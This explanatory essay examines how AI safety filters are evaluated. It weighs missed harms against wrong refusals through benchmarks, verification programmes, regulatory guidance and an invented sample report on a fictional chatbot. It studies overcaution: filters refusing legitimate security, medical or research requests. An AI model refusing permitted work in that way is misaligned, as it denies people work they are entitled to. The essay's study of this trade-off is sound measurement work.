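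Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that the model's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI also says that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and on attacks by its own staff and outsiders. A security company can't learn from either statement how often its work will be interrupted. In a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. It was discussing alignment tests, but the same caution applies to a perfect score on a set of harmful prompts.

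Gray Swan's tracker compares Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra without relying on the companies' own methods. But it measures only how often attacks succeed and leaves out wrong refusals.

### Different rules for verified users

Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, send requests that look just like an intruder's. Anthropic says the two differ in who is doing the work and what authorisation they have. It says Fable 5 will block such requests until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. Access programmes are meant to provide this context, which the prompt alone can't.

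Verifying users changes both numbers in the threshold rule, the probability that a user means harm and how bad a miss is relative to a wrong refusal. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 members of the public who ask a certain virology question mean harm, and that a miss is 5,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Answering then has an expected loss equal to 5 wrong refusals per request, while blocking causes at most one, so blocking is better. Among verified researchers, perhaps 1 in 100,000 means harm. A wrong refusal is also worse for them, say ten times as bad, because it delays their work, so a miss is only 500 times as bad as a wrong refusal. The expected loss from answering is then only 0.005 of a wrong refusal, so it is better to answer the same question when a verified researcher asks it.

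This is why Anthropic offers Mythos, with its looser safeguards, only to approved users. At the June launch, only cybersecurity and infrastructure partners could use Mythos 5, and the company planned a separate scheme to give a small number of biologists access, lifting the biology safeguards but keeping the cybersecurity ones. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations in either field could apply through expanded verification programmes. Keeping the two fields separate makes sense, since a record of vaccine research is little evidence that someone should have help with hacking.

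Anthropic also restricts the task instead of the user. Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for a person to review, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to all enterprise customers. Through it, they get some of the benefit of the stronger model but can't ask it to do other tasks.

OpenAI planned a similar sequence for Astra, with advanced cybersecurity work going first to a group of testers and then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also made Astra stricter with some users, training it so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from people the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This puts the extra refusals where misuse is more likely, but one mistaken flag can lead to a long series of wrong refusals for the same person.

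Verification can also go wrong. An approved researcher may have bad intentions or lose control of an account, and the damage could be large because approved users face weaker safeguards. A student or independent researcher with no institution to vouch for them may never get approval. The refusal rates in the companies' reports don't include people turned away at this stage.

Identity checks can also fail for all users at once. The June export controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

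## What should a safety evaluation report?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish different combinations of error rates, so outsiders can't compare their systems on both missed harms and wrong refusals. A common format would help, but researchers disagree about what it should contain. Some rank systems by the share of harm they catch. Others cap one error rate and minimise the other, combine the rates into a weighted score, or publish them all without combining them.

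### Ranking by harm caught

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 guards on 79,331 items and ranked them by recall, the share of harmful items each guard flagged. They reasoned that missing harmful content is riskier than flagging safe content. This ranking suits a buyer who considers misses far worse than false alarms and whose candidate guards all raise few false alarms. It also exposes guards that catch very little, such as GPT-OSS Safeguard, which missed 75% of the harmful items.

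If guards are ranked by recall, one that flagged everything would come first, with 100%. Its F1 would be 0.71, higher than that of eight of the 14 guards. Qwen Guard, which ranked first among the 14, caught 84% of harmful items but also flagged 46% of harmless ones.

Qwen Guard labels each item safe, unsafe or controversial, and the researchers counted "controversial" as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, recall would have fallen to 47% and the false-alarm rate to about 7%. Qwen Guard would then have ranked tenth instead of first. It would also have missed fewer unsafe items and raised fewer false alarms than GPT-OSS Safeguard, Llama Guard 4 or the small version of ShieldGemma.

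The harmless items are unusual too. All 35,938 come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text that an automatic tool scored for toxicity from 0 to 1. Harsh and colleagues treated any score up to 0.5 as harmless, and about 79% of the harmless items scored above 0.3. Ordinary requests to a chatbot would probably cause far fewer false alarms.

High recall can hide large differences in how often safety filters block harmless queries. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Llama Guard and ShieldGemma both blocked over 98% of harmful medical queries, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the harmless ones, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma.

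### Capping one error

Statisticians call the second method the Neyman-Pearson approach, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed it in the 1930s. They capped false alarms and then minimised misses, as Anthropic did when it limited refusals for its Constitutional Classifiers.

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, cap the miss rate instead. They turn a general-purpose model into a guard by giving it written instructions. The simpler of their two methods generates a set of candidate instructions and tests each on attacks not used to write them. It calculates an upper confidence limit for each candidate's miss rate, discards any candidate whose limit exceeds the cap, and picks the remaining one that blocks the fewest harmless requests. If no candidate qualifies, it picks none.

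The more candidates there are, the likelier it is that a bad one passes by luck, so each faces a stricter test. At 95% confidence, the number of attacks each candidate must face without a single miss is:

| Cap on the miss rate | One candidate | Twenty candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 117 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,989 |

A cap on missed harm is easy to understand and to write into a contract, but the guarantee covers only attacks like those in the test. A cap also doesn't account for the extra false alarms that come with the last improvement. On Harsh and colleagues' figures, a buyer who allowed 25% of harm through would choose Nemotron Safety, with a false-alarm rate of 31%. A buyer who allowed only 20% would have to choose Qwen Guard, at 46%. If 1% of requests were harmful, the stricter cap would be worthwhile only if a miss were over 200 times as bad as a false alarm.

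The strictest cap on missed harms is zero. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes setting the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful item, so that the guard misses none of them. A single harmful item with an unusually low score could lower the threshold enough to cause many false alarms. Catching every known harmful item also doesn't guarantee that the guard will catch new ones.

Someone also has to choose the cap. Jawad and colleagues leave it to the user of their method, and Anthropic set its own.

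### Adding up with published weights

A weighted score makes the value judgment visible. Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMTB-Audit*, built one for AI systems that check proposed cancer treatments against a patient's genetic results. They wrote 500 synthetic lung cancer cases. The system labels each treatment as supported, partially supported (reasonable, but a specialist should review it), unsupported, or impossible to judge because information is missing. The score is:

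Safety Score = 100 × [0.30(1 − R) + 0.20A + 0.20M + 0.15W + 0.10V + 0.05C]

R is the share of unsupported treatments that the system approves. The table explains the other terms and compares the researchers' own rule-based checker with GPT-4o, which had retrieved evidence and instructions to verify it. (The values of C come from working backwards from the totals.)

| Component | Weight | Rule-based checker | GPT-4o with evidence |
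|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported treatments not approved (1 − R) | 0.30 | 100% | 100% |
| F1 for referring cases to a doctor (A) | 0.20 | 69% | 87% |
| Cases with missing information flagged (M) | 0.20 | 93% | 80% |
| Wrong drugs caught (W) | 0.15 | 100% | 100% |
| Unsuitable gene variants caught (V) | 0.10 | 100% | 100% |
| Missing caveats caught (C) | 0.05 | About 100% | About 50% |
| Safety Score | | 92.4 | 90.9 |

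Ashrafi and colleagues raised and lowered each weight by 0.05 and found that the ranking did not change. A slightly larger change reverses it. If the weight on referrals rises from 0.20 and the others shrink in proportion, GPT-4o ties with the checker at about 0.26 and leads by 90.4 to 89.5 at 0.30. Anyone can check this because the researchers published the weights and most of the component results.

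The choice of components matters more than the weights. "Caught" means any label except "supported", and no component directly penalises rejecting a good treatment. A system that called every treatment unsupported would score at least 80, more than four of the eight language-model set-ups tested. This helps explain how GPT-4o came within two points of the checker while labelling only 55% of cases correctly, against 91%. (The checker shares its rules and evidence with the benchmark, so its own result is not independent evidence of quality.)

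The paper's separate over-refusal rate also combines opposite errors. Another GPT-4o set-up has a rate of 100% because it mislabelled all 60 partially supported treatments, but it rejected only 29 of them. It approved the other 31 without the caveats they needed.

### Publishing the whole profile

Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) argue in *ADMITBench* for keeping the components of a score separate. Their framework evaluates language models' advice to industrial plant operators. Each recommendation must pass five checks: the record is complete, the evidence is valid, the model has understood the hazard, the action is permitted, and the physical consequences are acceptable. A recommendation that fails any check gets no total score, so a useful suggestion can't make up for a dangerous one.

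Misra and colleagues calculate a weighted total for recommendations that pass, but they treat it as secondary. They want evaluators to publish the separate results alongside it and show how other plausible weights would change the total, because two systems can have the same total and fail in different ways. They haven't yet published results for any models.

Strict checks suit defects that nothing could excuse. They are less useful for balancing missed harms against wrong refusals, because nearly every filter makes some errors of both kinds. A limit of zero would disqualify almost all filters, and a limit above zero is a cap again. The proposal's separate reporting is more useful for this trade-off, because it lets readers calculate net benefit at a known cost ratio or, like Flores and colleagues, average the regret over a plausible range of ratios.

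### Three objections to profiles

Buyers and regulators eventually have to choose a system, and they can't tell which is best from a page of rates. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* leads with average F1 for this reason, then shows both kinds of error. It advises buyers to favour recall for uses such as clinical tools, and letting safe content through for uses such as consumer chat. The company produced the benchmark in partnership with NVIDIA, one of the developers it ranks.

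Much of the choice needs no weights, because a system that makes fewer errors of both kinds is better at any cost ratio. If Qwen Guard's two settings both count as options, nine of the other 13 guards do worse on both errors than some alternative, though a few only narrowly. A range of cost ratios settles most of the rest. At 1% prevalence, Harsh and colleagues' results give:

| Cheapest option | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | How many false alarms one miss is worth |
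|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 100% | 0% | Below 15 |
| Qwen Guard, flagging only "unsafe" | 53% | 7% | 15 to 79 |
| Nemotron Safety | 23% | 31% | 79 to 218 |
| Qwen Guard, also flagging "controversial" | 16% | 46% | 218 to 334 |
| Flag everything | 0% | 100% | Above 334 |

The setting that won on recall is the best choice in only one fairly narrow range. On ordinary traffic, with fewer false alarms, some guard would probably be worth using over a much wider range. (These false-alarm rates come from the published recall and precision. The paper's own charts show higher rates for most guards, without explaining why.)

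Another objection is that a developer with 20 numbers can advertise the most flattering one. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that measurements can be "oversimplified" or "gamed". A single score doesn't prevent this, since someone who decided how to count "controversial" after seeing the results could have put Qwen Guard first or tenth. Publishing the test plan, the choice of headline rates and the range of cost ratios before the test begins does help. The range has to be narrow enough to be informative, because almost any system is best at some ratio between one and a million.

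Error rates are harder to compare in small subgroups. Harsh and colleagues' benchmark has only 173 items about suicide and self-harm. One guard, MD-Judge, missed one of them, and Qwen Guard missed four. The 95% intervals for their miss rates are roughly 0% to 3.2% and 0.6% to 5.8%, so the data can't show which guard is better. Evaluators should print such intervals beside every rate and use wider ones when they single out the worst of many groups. With 40 groups, about two ordinary 95% intervals will exclude the true rate by chance. Even with intervals, the benchmark can't show how often guards wrongly flag harmless questions about self-harm, because all 173 items are harmful.

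### Who should set the weights?

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) argues that choosing a metric, balancing it against others and setting a pass mark all involve judgments about acceptable risk. Engineers often make these judgments without discussing them.

Users bear the wrong refusals and potential victims bear the missed harms, so they would choose different trade-offs between the two. The company has its own interests. It loses customers when its model refuses too much, and it may face lawsuits or a scandal when the model refuses too little. NIST leaves organisations to define a reasonable risk tolerance where no guidelines exist. This lets the company decide how much risk of severe harm to strangers is acceptable, even though it rarely bears all of the harm itself.

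A public body would be a better choice to set the minimum weight on those harms, since victims have no say in the company's decisions and can't switch to a competitor. It should also hear from users whose requests were refused, because a regulator blamed for disasters but not for refusals may set the weight too high. Operators and their users can reasonably set the weight for milder harms and for cases where the same person would bear the consequences of either error.

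The groups don't always have to agree on how bad a miss is to make the same choice. If users thought a miss was as bad as 20 false alarms and victims' representatives said 70, both would choose the same setting of Qwen Guard in the table above. If the representatives said 200, they would choose Nemotron Safety instead, and somebody would have to settle the dispute. A report that covers the whole range lets readers see whether their disagreement changes the choice.

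### What official guidance requires

American guidance is voluntary. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) comes close to recommending an error profile. It advises organisations to consider false-positive and false-negative rates, use realistic test sets and document their methods, but makes breakdowns of results optional. It leaves thresholds to human judgment and recommends resolving trade-offs transparently. NIST is now revising the framework. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes refusal testing from the scope of its best-practice document.

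The EU AI Act sets binding rules on accuracy but names no metric and no minimum. *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and providers to declare that level and the metrics they used. These duties start in December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, and a general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, providers must also justify their metrics and report accuracy for relevant groups of people. The researchers expect the technical standards now in preparation to leave the value judgments to providers.

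The European Commission says online services' yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act should include the accuracy and error rate of their automated content moderation. A single error rate could hide the same difference that 95% accuracy hides between Systems A and B. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, criticises the required reports for leaving out precision and recall, but thinks closer scrutiny of the largest platforms may eventually produce these figures.

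None of these documents requires the developer of a general chatbot to publish a miss rate and a wrong-refusal rate side by side.

### A sample report

The chatbot Larkspur and all the figures below are invented. The report compares a new version, Larkspur 2.1, with the version in use, 2.0.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Larkspur 2.1, a public chatbot with a filter on its answers, at default settings |
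| Tester | Fenwick Test Lab, paid by the developer, 2–13 November 2026 |
| Harmless requests | 20,000 from October traffic, plus 1,400 on sensitive subjects |
| Harmful requests | 1,000 mild, 1,000 moderate and 600 severe, all written in September 2026 |
| Judging | Two people read every answer to a harmful request, and a third settled the 4% on which they disagreed. A model identified refusals of harmless requests and people confirmed each one. A random 3,000 of the other answers contained no refusals. |
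| Assumed traffic | Per 100,000 requests: 500 mild, 100 moderate and 1 severe. The severe figure is a guess. |
| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Mild 1 to 10, moderate 10 to 100, severe 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Who set the costs | Four users, four members of victims' groups and four security specialists, who published the range on 1 September |

| Error rate, with 95% interval | Larkspur 2.0 | Larkspur 2.1 |
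|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals, ordinary traffic | 0.30% (0.23–0.39%) | 0.60% (0.50–0.72%) |
| Wrong refusals, chemistry (500 requests) | 1.6% (0.7–3.1%) | 4.0% (2.5–6.1%) |
| Wrong refusals, cybersecurity (500) | 3.0% (1.7–4.9%) | 7.0% (4.9–9.6%) |
| Wrong refusals, religious groups (400) | 1.0% (0.3–2.5%) | 2.0% (0.9–3.9%) |
| Misses, mild | 15.0% (12.8–17.4%) | 8.0% (6.4–9.9%) |
| Misses, moderate | 8.0% (6.4–9.9%) | 3.0% (2.0–4.3%) |
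| Misses, severe | 4.0% (2.6–5.9%) | 0.5% (0.1–1.5%) |
| Severe tasks broken within 100 attempts (50 tasks) | 30% (18–45%) | 12% (5–24%) |

| Total cost per 100,000 requests, in false alarms | Lowest costs | Five times the lowest | Highest costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkspur 2.0 | 493 | 1,273 | 2,248 |
| Larkspur 2.1 | 671 | 971 | 1,346 |
| Answer everything | 2,500 | 12,500 | 25,000 |
| Refuse everything | 99,399 | 99,399 | 99,399 |

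| Conclusion | Entry |
|---|---|
| Which version is better | 2.1, if misses cost more than about 2.5 times the lowest figures. Nine of the 12 panel members chose costs above that. |
| If severe requests are ten times as common | 2.1 is better across the whole range |
| Limits | English only, and one conversation at a time. The cost totals assume that each harmful request is tried once. |
| Decision | Release 2.1, and retest refusals of cybersecurity questions by February 2027 |
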